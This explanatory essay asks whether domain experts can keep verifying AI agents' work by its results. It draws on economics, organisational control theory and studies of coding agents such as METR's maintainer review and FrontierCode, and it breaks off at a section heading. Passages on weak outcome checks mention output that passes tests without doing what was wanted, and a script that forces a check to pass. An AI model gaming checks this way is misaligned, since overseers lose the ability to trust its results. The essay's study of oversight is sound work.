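# Expert checking of automated work by its results: whether it can last as automation spreads

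## What it means to check automated work by its result

In expert checking by results, a person who knows the field supervises a machine's work by judging whether the result is what they wanted, without following every step the machine took. People have long supervised one another this way. A restaurant owner, for example, tastes the sauce instead of standing over the cook. The practice matters more now because of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. Agents do work that used to take a skilled person hours, and do it faster than anyone can watch.

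Someone can judge automated work by whether its result is what the owner wanted, regardless of how the machine produced it (an *outcome check*), or by inspecting the steps the machine took (a *process check*).

Suppose an accountant at a wholesale firm has to check that two ledgers agree at the end of January. The supplier ledger lists every unpaid invoice by supplier, in one file per month. The general ledger has a single figure for everything the firm owes its suppliers, $618,400. The accountant asks an AI agent to write a script that reads the monthly files, lists what the firm owes each supplier, and compares the total with the general ledger. The script's total is also $618,400, so the accountant approves the list for payment.

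The list is wrong in two places. The script is meant to discard duplicate invoices, but it compares only date and amount, and only within one month's file. In December a haulage company and a cleaning company each billed $4,200 on the same day, so the script dropped the cleaner's invoice as a duplicate of the haulier's. The haulier's invoice, still unpaid, appeared again in the January file, and the script counted it a second time. The two errors cancel out in the total, but the firm is about to pay the haulier twice and the cleaner not at all.

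Comparing the totals was an outcome check, and it missed both errors. The firm wanted a correct balance for each supplier, and matching totals are only weak evidence of that. A better outcome check would have been to compare the balances with the statements that suppliers send out. An accountant who did this would have found both errors without opening the script. A process check could also have worked, since anyone who reads the duplicate rule and knows that two suppliers can bill the same sum on the same day will see the problem. This requires someone who can read code as well as ledgers.

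The accountant is the *domain expert*, a person who knows a field well enough to tell a good result from a bad one. Each wrong balance is a *defect*, meaning anything in a result that its owner would send back if they knew of it. Both are also *subtle errors*, because the result looks right to a competent person who inspects it in the usual way. They become *escaped defects* once the list goes to the payments desk. The accountant finds out when the cleaning firm rings to ask for its money, perhaps in March. The *feedback delay* is the time between finishing the work and learning whether it was right.

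### How the truth about a result comes out

Feedback delay varies a great deal from one kind of work to another, and so does whatever settles the matter in the end.

Some results can be checked at once, without anyone's judgment. A program runs or crashes, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. An *automated grader*, a program or model that scores a result without a person, can often do the whole check. Programmers' test suites are the usual example. The comparison of ledger totals looked like this kind of check too, so some caution is warranted when relying on one, because the owner may have wanted more than the test measures.

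Other results, such as a legal memo, have no test suite and need expert judgement. A second lawyer can read the memo and say the same day whether the argument holds, but this takes up a lawyer's time, and two good lawyers may disagree.

It takes weeks or years to see whether a patient recovers after a medical treatment, and even an expert cannot check that result on the first day.

The quality of some results may never become known. Economists call goods of this kind *credence goods*, after Darby and Karni (1973), who wrote in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* of "credence qualities" that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ was diseased, and the patient cannot tell whether it was. A later economics paper, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, notes that new brake shoes work just as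 well when a garage fits them too early as when it fits them on time. Conversely, it notes that a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. Checking a credence good by its outcome can therefore pass needless work and condemn sound work.

"Never" is a little too strong, though. On Darby and Karni's definition, assessing a credence quality takes additional, costly information, and sometimes a buyer can pay to get it. A pathologist can examine the appendix, for example. Whether something is a credence good also depends on who is judging it. A client who buys a memo from a law firm mostly has to take it on trust, while a lawyer who gets the same memo from an AI agent can judge it. The economists were mainly worried about sellers who exploit what the buyer cannot see, but automated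 work can cause the same difficulty without anyone being dishonest, as the ledger script did.

A single occupation can include all four kinds. In one week, an accountant can encounter a script that runs or fails, a tax opinion that a colleague has to read, an estimate of bad debts that can be checked against next year's payments, and advice on company structure whose alternative nobody will try.

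### Control by output, by behaviour or by shared norms

Managers faced a version of this problem long before they had AI agents. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the organisation theorist William Ouchi asked how an organisation can keep work on course when the people who do it only partly share its aims. He observed that a manager can measure only two things, what workers do and what results from it. Which of these is useful depends on how well the organisation can measure its output and how well it understands the process that produces it.

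| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Output easy to measure** | Control by behaviour or by output (Apollo moon programme) | Control by output (fashion boutique) |
| **Output hard to measure** | Control by behaviour (tin-can plant) | Control by shared norms (research laboratory) |

The examples in the table are Ouchi's. In a tin-can plant, if the workers and machines all follow the right steps, good cans come out, so the manager doesn't need to inspect them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure each buyer's markdowns, stock turnover and profit margin. A corporate research laboratory has neither option, because nobody can write rules for making discoveries and people may need ten, twenty or even fifty years to appreciate what one was worth. It relies instead on what Ouchi called "clan" control, which means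 carefully selecting staff whose long schooling has taught them to want the right things.

In the Apollo case, the output measure was perfect, since the capsule either came back or it didn't, and engineers could also specify every step. If cost were the only concern, an organisation would choose the cheaper check. Yet Ouchi's answer was to have hundreds of ground controllers watch every step, because a single failure was unacceptable. Even an accurate check of the outcome can't prevent harm that has already happened.

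Control by output is another name for the outcome check, and control by behaviour is another name for the process check. A program that runs or crashes belongs in the top row of the table. A treatment whose effect takes five years to show starts in the bottom row and moves up when the results arrive, which is too late for the patients who have already taken it. Until then, doctors can check only whether the treatment follows a procedure they have reason to trust. Credence goods stay in the bottom row. The legal memo is the hardest to place. A lawyer's reading is a slow and imperfectly reliable kind of measurement, so the memo belongs in the top row if a competent lawyer is there to read it and in the bottom row if not. On this view, a domain expert makes it possible to measure output that could not otherwise be measured.

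Ouchi also gave a reason to want work in the top row. One company's purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers with a staff of 22, while the warehouse that stored and shipped the items employed about 1,400. The purchasing officers collected three or four quotes for each item and let competition set the price, and their department could sample the parts that arrived. They never had to work out whether a manufacturer ran its plant well. Warehouse foremen couldn't rely on such checks and spent the day watching people. Comparing the headcounts somewhat overstates the saving, since most of the 1,400 were moving goods and not supervising anyone, and managers were a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff (one in seven) than of the warehouse staff (about one in nine). But people who can judge a product do save the effort of learning how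 the factory works.

Ouchi warned that when output measures are imprecise, a control system that rests on them tends to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". If the accountant's only test is that the difference be zero, a script that forces the difference to zero will pass. Ouchi and Maguire had earlier studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that control by output and control by behaviour are independent, so more of one does not mean less of the other. Their evidence suggested that managers use output measures when they need to show others legitimate evidence of performance, and watch behaviour when they know how the work should be done. This may be one way people come to rely on tests like the accountant's, since a matching total is excellent evidence to show others whether or not it is a good test.

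The scheme needs some adjusting to fit AI agents. "Understanding the process" can now mean understanding the script or understanding why the model wrote it that way. The accountant, or a colleague who reads code, can follow every line of the script, but nobody can explain in the same detail why the model wrote the duplicate rule as it did. That hardly matters for the ledger, because the script does the reconciling, but it matters more when the agent's own judgement is the product, as with the memo. The bottom right cell is also harder to fill. Clan control depends on years of shared schooling and a stable membership, and the nearest counterpart for a model is its developer's training, in which the accountant had no part. Ouchi's summary was that people who work together must either trust each other or monitor each other closely. The accountant has less reason to trust an AI agent, so checking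 its work matters more.

### How far automation has gone

The ledger script is a small job by the standards of late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the *time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, timing people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then giving models the same tasks. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours on the older set of tasks are unreliable. In November 2026 METR added tasks that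 would take people far longer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is probably more reliable than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ.

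A model with a time horizon of ten hours would fail half the tasks of that length, so it could not simply take over ten-hour jobs. Someone would have to find out which results were wrong. METR can do this easily because it picks tasks whose answers are easy to check. It describes the tasks in its earlier set as self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria that suit automatic scoring. Most of what an accountant or a lawyer does is harder to check.

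On work that people have to judge, the models look weaker. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That is hard to reconcile with METR's own wording in the same article, which describes newer models as "borderline above the bar" on this task and those of a year earlier as "clearly below" it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's real work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of general capability.

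One cause of this unevenness is that developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and easy way to recognise success, which exists for coding and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. So AI has advanced fastest where outcomes are easiest to check. As it moves into other work, people will have to read, wait for or take on trust more of its results.

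The question is whether domain experts can keep judging automated work by its results as AI systems do more of it, work faster, and make errors that are harder to see. One answer is that they can, because recognising a good result is easier than producing one and the people who wanted the work know best what they wanted. Another is that checking will fall behind, because output grows much faster than the time competent people have to inspect it. A third is that machines will take over the judging too, as automated graders and *AI reviewers* (models that look for defects in work by a person or another model) begin to find more defects than people do, at lower cost.

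## The case that people who know the field remain the judges

People who expect domain experts to remain the judges of automated work argue that agents will write better code, but much of what a firm wants from that code will still be known only to the experts. For example, an accountant who can't write Python still knows that two suppliers can bill the same sum on the same day. An agent writing a ledger script may not have that rule in its instructions, because nobody thought to include it.

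The expert's job then changes but doesn't disappear. The accountant spends less time adding up invoices and more time deciding which rules the script should follow and whether the list is good enough to pay from. Those decisions may also become more valuable once the adding up takes almost no effort.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb made a version of this argument in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), before language models could do much office work. They treated AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, meaning the use of known information to generate new information. They compared it with the spreadsheet. Before the late 1970s, bookkeepers spent hours recomputing figures whenever an assumption changed. Spreadsheet software took over this work, and accountants and analysts became far more productive.

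In the standard theory of choice, a decision maker picks the action x with the highest expected payoff:

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

θ is the state of the world, s is a prediction, F(θ | s) is the probability of each state given the prediction, and u(x, θ) is what action x is worth in that state. Better prediction improves F. The theory usually takes u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assumed that somebody has to spend time and effort working it out, and they called this work *judgement*. For example, a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment can use a model to estimate the chance of fraud, but it can't act on the estimate until it knows how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

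Some invented numbers make the model easier to follow. A firm can keep its present supplier, which is worth 0, or switch to a new one, which will either gain it 100 or lose it 150. Demand next year is equally likely to be high or low. Nobody has yet worked out whether switching pays when demand is high or when it is low, and the odds are even in each case. The firm's average gain depends on what it has to go on:

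| | No forecast of demand | Perfect forecast of demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody works out the payoffs** | 0 | 0 |
| **A manager works out the payoffs** | 25 | 50 |

If nobody works out the payoffs, switching is worth −25 on average, so the firm doesn't switch. A perfect forecast of demand doesn't help on its own, because the firm still doesn't know whether switching pays at that level of demand. One time in four, a manager who works out the payoffs without a forecast will find that switching pays whatever the demand, and the firm then gains 100. With a forecast as well, the manager only needs switching to pay at the forecast level of demand, which it does half the time, so the forecast doubles the value of the manager's judgement.

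Agrawal and colleagues showed more generally that prediction and judgement are complements: each makes the other more valuable, "as long as judgment isn't too difficult". When very many states are possible, though, the effect of better prediction on judgement depends heavily on whether it lets the firm automate the whole decision. Their companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), drew the same distinction for jobs, between predictions that help a person decide and predictions that let a machine decide. For example, once people at a bank have settled for good how much each kind of mistake matters, software can approve payments using judgement they supplied months earlier.

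The judgement could also move to a different expert. Agrawal and colleagues discussed a scan on which a machine puts the chance that a liver mass is benign at about two in three. They left open whether the radiologist, a doctor later in the patient's care, or someone in a new job combining radiology and pathology should weigh the risk of a needless biopsy against that of a missed cancer.

Judgement in the economists' sense is also only part of checking results. It covers knowing that the firm would rather hold the list for a day than pay the wrong supplier. Noticing that the script dropped the cleaning company's invoice is prediction in their terms, since a good enough model could supply that fact. An expert who checks the list does both, but the economic argument gives a reason to expect only that people will keep deciding what matters, not that they will keep finding the mistakes.

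The model leaves judgement to humans partly because it assumes that an AI can't work out a person's preferences. When the economists wrote, that was true apart from rudimentary experiments. An agent can now read a firm's payment policy and old correspondence and make a reasonable guess, so how much people still decide should be measured.

### Who decides what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoe Hitzig and colleagues, analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, sold by Anthropic, which also develops the Claude models. All the sessions were interactive, meaning that a person and the agent took turns. About 56% of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code or for directing other agents. In the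 rest, people ran software, planned, analysed data or wrote documents.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a model read the transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

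This is roughly the division of labour that the optimistic view predicts. Whoever decides what counts as done sets the standard for checking the outcome, and people mostly kept such decisions while leaving the steps to the agent. A typical session had only about four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per instruction. Still, Claude made the other 30% of the planning decisions, so it was already doing part of what the economists had reserved for people.

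Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applied to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. Anthropic's example of an expert is much like the accountant with the ledgers. This person has never used Python but specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong.

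Hitzig and colleagues couldn't ask users whether they had got what they wanted, so they relied on the transcripts here too. A model classified whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, and then rated the evidence. A session counted as a *verified success* if the model classified it as successful and found at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers also identified sessions with problems, where the transcript showed errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

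| Share of sessions | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

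To make these rates comparable, the researchers matched sessions as closely as they could by month, subject, kind of work, estimated value and the user's broad occupational group. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code.

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only a little better than intermediates. This supports the optimistic view, because it suggests that a working grasp of a field is enough and that many people could do the checking. The troubled sessions matter most for checking, because the user had to get the agent back on course after something went wrong. In those sessions, experts reached a verified success nearly four times as often as novices.

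Knowing how to program mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group, and managers were slightly ahead of it. That may be because directing people is good practice for directing an agent, although Hitzig and colleagues also suspected that managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Most users outside software occupations probably couldn't have done a process check by reading the code, but they succeeded about as often as people who could.

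Experts also seemed to supervise less closely. An instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap reflects differences in task, month, occupation and model. After the researchers controlled for these, each step up the expertise scale still came with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% and 60% more over four steps.

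### How far the coding evidence goes

Hitzig and colleagues didn't observe whether the code worked or whether anyone used it afterwards. A model reading the transcript of the ledger job would very likely have recorded a verified success even though the cleaning company was still unpaid, so the study can't show whether experts catch subtle errors.

The ratings are also partly circular, because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and the request also makes the session more likely to end with passing tests, which count as a hard sign of success. This could produce some of the link between expertise and verified success even if expertise had no effect. An easy task might also make its user look competent.

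The looser measure is less affected by the problem with tests because it doesn't require hard evidence of success. By that measure, 23% of novice sessions failed to reach even partial success, compared with 8–9% of sessions at intermediate level and above. The difference is still large, so expertise probably helps. It is harder to say how much, and the doubling in verified success may not be an accurate measure of the effect.

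Even if the effect is real, it might have little to do with checking. Experts give better instructions, and an agent with better instructions makes fewer mistakes. The study doesn't separate the effect of instructions from the effect of checking. If the benefit comes mostly from the instructions, experts will remain useful for giving them, but that doesn't show that they are good judges of the results.

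The sample also favours the optimistic view. The 70% figure describes users who chose to stay involved, because the researchers excluded automated sessions, in which nobody takes turns with the agent. They acknowledge that these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. People who have stopped supervising are more likely to be found in them.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and its conclusion that coding agents reward expertise and don't replace it is convenient for a company that sells them to experts. The researchers checked some of the model's classifications against automatic records. In one check, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. But no automatic record can confirm that a user was an expert. The researchers also warned that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard.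 This counts against the view that people will remain the judges, since the work was already hard for people to judge from the record.

Hitzig and colleagues wrote that if the advantage of expertise begins to shrink over time, models are starting to supply the essential judgement that users now bring. That would count against their own conclusion. The gap in success between software occupations and the rest stayed the same over the seven months, even as both groups succeeded more often, but that gap concerns a background in coding, not knowledge of the task. A shrinking advantage would also be hard to interpret. Experts might lose their advantage because the agent works well without their help, or because its remaining errors are so subtle that experts miss them as often as novices do. Only the first would be good news, but the transcripts would look much the same in both cases.

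### What maintainers send back

A better test of experts as judges would give them finished work that has already passed an automated check. METR (2026) ran such a test with *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source software project. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 such projects. An automated grader runs tests to decide whether an AI agent's fix for a problem works. The maintainers were asked whether they would merge each fix (accept it into the project).

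This was an outcome check, even though the maintainers read the code. For the accountant, the script was only a means to a correct list. A software project has to maintain its code for years, so readable code that fits the rest of the project is part of the outcome its owners want. Their decision to merge the code or send it back also comes very close to defining what counts as a defect.

METR recruited four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems, along with 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which fixes the models had written.

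About half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among the maintainers. Averaged over the models, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated grader's. The grader seldom rejected good fixes. In a small extra sample of fixes that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

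The maintainers sent fixes back for three main reasons: the code was of poor quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions; the fix broke something else in the project; or it didn't properly solve the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that many of the rejections were due to basic functional errors and not just style, which makes the result harder to dismiss as fussiness about formatting.

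The mix of reasons for rejecting fixes varied with the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its test-passing fixes to be functionally wrong. On many problems where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than Anthropic's models. Gains on the tests were related to gains in the maintainers' judgment but did not reliably predict them.

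METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate, but METR considered the large difference between them robust.

### How consistent the maintainers were

The 47 human fixes were a check on how reliable the maintainers' own decisions were. Their projects had already reviewed and merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time.

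METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap between maintainers and tests grows from 24 points to 35. The 68% figure comes from a sample of 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's published intervals don't account for that uncertainty.

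The disagreement was mostly about whether a fix was finished. On average, the maintainers rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to something they would merge, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. So two experts may well agree that a piece of work is nearly right and still disagree on whether to accept it. The study's conditions probably added to the disagreement, because the problems were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have been stricter or looser than they would be with a colleague waiting for an answer.

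Nobody merged the rejected fixes to see what would happen, so the study can't establish that the maintainers were right each time. It shows that people who own a product want things its tests don't measure. For code quality, that is nearly enough to show the maintainers were right, because the owners' wishes largely determine what counts as good. But a maintainer who rejects a fix because of a bug could be mistaken, since whether the bug exists doesn't depend on what the owners want.

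METR did not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thought better prompting could likely resolve many of the remaining problems. These caveats weaken the study as evidence about what AI can do, but not as evidence for the role of experts. If an agent needs feedback to get a fix accepted, someone who knows what the project requires has to provide it, unless an AI reviewer can.

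METR's study supports a large gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rate at the time, but it gives little evidence about whether that gap was growing. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, well within the noise, when METR counted only models that were the best available when they came out.

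### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems and solutions have entered models' training data. Contamination inflates test scores, so it might explain part of the gap. But a model that had memorized the fix a project actually merged should also have been more likely to satisfy the maintainers.

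The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain and wrote down what a fix would need before they would merge it. A fix scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a *blocker*. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements, such as readability, it meets.

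One task is to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to block the change, and an ordinary test of the output would have missed it.

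Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models that Cognition tested in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. The developers chose the tasks to be difficult, and a fix can pass every blocker and still lose points, so these scores don't mean that maintainers would reject nearly nine in ten fixes in everyday work. Cognition also has an interest in showing that coding needs more than passing tests, since it competes on quality. Stronger models have come out since June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard already uses version 2.0. The June results do show that much newer models than METR's could still write code that works but that a maintainer wouldn't want.

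There are signs of a similar gap in autumn 2026. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original set, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, using the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are probably less exact than they look, because they compare different tasks as well as different ways of judging them, and the benchmark horizons are estimates, not measurements. Even if the ratio were much smaller, a company would still have many results that look finished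 but aren't.

None of this shows that a person has to do the sorting, and FrontierCode is a partial counterexample. Its maintainers set the standards but don't read each new fix. Automatic tests check what they can, and a language model assesses qualities such as readability against the maintainers' written criteria. This is much like the bank that decides in advance how much weight to give each kind of mistake and leaves individual payments to software.

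Writing down the criteria was slow work, though. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, including several rounds of review and attempts to get a deliberately bad solution past the grader. That comes to over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition can reuse the criteria for every model it tests. A firm whose agents do a different job each day would need experts to repeat much of that judgement for each job, and they may not have time to judge every result, even if they can judge each one well.

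## The case that checking falls behind as output grows

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the economics of a shortage of time for expert checking. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect machines to make such work so cheap that growth will depend on how much of the output people can verify. They thank four chatbots for executing their paper and credit themselves with "intent and verification", the same division of labour they foresee for many other people.

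### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues imagine all the tasks in an economy laid out along a line and give each task two costs. One is the cost to automate it:

cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

A task's complexity is roughly how many things a machine would have to measure to do it well. Knowledge includes public information and what a firm keeps to itself, such as its records of unusual cases. Computing power and knowledge keep growing, so the cost of automating falls for every task. Once it drops below the wage of the person who does the task now, a firm has reason to automate.

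The other is the cost to verify the result:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

In this argument, verification means an expert checking the outcome of the work. Experience lowers the cost because a practised expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting to see. The person who wants the work has a *verification budget*, which is the most they will pay for a check. Experts can affordably verify a task if the check costs less than that budget.

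Suppose an expert earns $80 an hour and has an experience score of 4, and the budget is $500. If it takes ten working hours for it to become clear whether a result is right, verifying it costs 80 × 10 ÷ 4 = $200, which is within the budget. If it takes eight working weeks, or 320 hours, the cost is $6,400, which is far over the budget. Hiring someone more experienced may not help. An expert with a score of 8 and the same wage would cut the cost to $3,200, but one who earned $200 an hour would raise it to $8,000. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease", and they think it could affect the most demanding fields, where pay may rise faster than the time that experience saves.

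### The measurability gap

The model's main quantities are shares of all tasks, including the share that machines can do for less than a person's wage and the share that experts can affordably verify. The *measurability gap* is the first share minus the second. Catalini and colleagues also define the *verifiable share*, which covers only tasks that meet both conditions.

Suppose a wholesale firm has ten tasks. Machines can do eight of them cheaply, experts can verify five affordably, and four are in both groups.

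| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | 4 tasks (such as reconciling ledgers) | 4 tasks (such as advising on company structure) |
| **Too costly to automate** | 1 task (counting stock in the warehouse) | 1 task (settling a quarrel with an old supplier) |

The measurability gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The firm's exposure is 0.4, because there are four tasks out of ten that it can automate but can't afford to check. The gap is smaller because the 0.5 includes the stock count, which no machine does. Being able to recount the stock doesn't help anyone judge advice on company structure. In general, the gap understates the exposure by exactly the share of tasks that experts can verify but machines can't cheaply do, so it never overstates the exposure.

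The gap can even be negative. If machines could do four of the wholesaler's ten tasks and experts could verify six, with only two tasks in both groups, the gap would be −0.2, yet the firm could automate two tasks without an affordable check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the exposure drives the risk. They keep the gap as a "pressure gauge" because it converges with the exposure as automation spreads. If machines could do all ten tasks and experts could still verify only five, both figures would be 0.5.

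Until then, the choice of figure affects the model's results. Catalini and colleagues use the gap to work out *alignment*, the degree to which agents do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over time, alignment settles at

T ÷ (T + ηΔ)

where T is the share of human time that goes into steering and verification, η is how readily agents drift when nobody corrects them, and Δ is the gap, or zero if the gap is negative. With T at 0.2 and η at 1, a gap of 0.3 gives an alignment of 0.40. Putting in the exposure of 0.4 instead gives 0.33. In the example with the negative gap, alignment would settle at a perfect 1 while two tasks still had no affordable check. For an economy that is only partly automated, the exposure is the better figure to use.

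### One agent or a hundred

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected human judgement to become more valuable as the price of prediction fell. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will learn much of that judgement themselves by simulating the consequences of each choice. Their other argument holds even if agents never learn it. A person "can judge a single agent's output", they write, but when a hundred agents work at once, the person is limited by how much output they can check, not by how much they understand.

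Suppose the accountant needs 20 minutes to check one supplier list properly, and so can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If a hundred agents each produce a list every hour, they produce 800 in that day, and the accountant can check 3% of them.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being able to recognise good work is enough. It doesn't show that judgement loses its value, since an hour of the accountant's time is probably worth more with 800 lists waiting than with 20. The disagreement is about what happens to the 776 lists the accountant doesn't check.

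The amount of checking also depends on how much the lists differ. If all hundred agents run the same script, a colleague who reads code can check its duplicate rule once, which is Ouchi's control by behaviour, but if each agent writes its own script, the colleague has to check all hundred.

### Why firms may deploy unchecked work

Catalini and colleagues expect that many firms won't cut output when they can't check everything, because the firms get the savings from automation while other people bear part of the cost of mistakes.

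For example, suppose agents produce 1,000 results a month and each saves the firm $50. Twenty of the results are wrong, and each of those does $2,000 of harm, of which the firm pays a fifth. Checking costs $30 per result and catches every error.

| Per month | Savings | Cost of checking | Harm to the firm | Harm to others | Firm's gain | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchecked** | $50,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $32,000 | $42,000 | $10,000 |
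| **Checked** | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The firm does better without checks, although everyone taken together does worse. It would start checking only if it had to pay for more than three quarters of the harm.

In the model, a firm raises its verification budget until another dollar spent on checks would save it no more than a dollar. The budget therefore grows with the firm's liability and the number of agents it runs, and shrinks if the agents are better aligned. If the firm pays for almost none of the harm, the budget falls to the minimum.

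Delay in discovering failures makes the problem worse. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that passes its tests and meets its targets but doesn't do what people wanted, a failure nobody discovers until later. The list that left the cleaning company unpaid is a small example. Competition can also make the problem worse. As with other credence goods, buyers may be unable to tell checked work from unchecked work, and then a firm that pays for checks has higher costs but can't charge more.

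Leaving work unchecked isn't always a mistake. If a wrong result costs $5 to put right, nobody should spend $30 looking for it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying experts where failure is expensive, as in health care, finance and defence, and to ration their time by having them check only samples. The accountant could use an *audit sample*, a random part of the work that someone checks closely to judge the quality of the whole, to estimate how many of the other 776 lists are wrong, but not to find out which ones.

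### Problems with the cost formula

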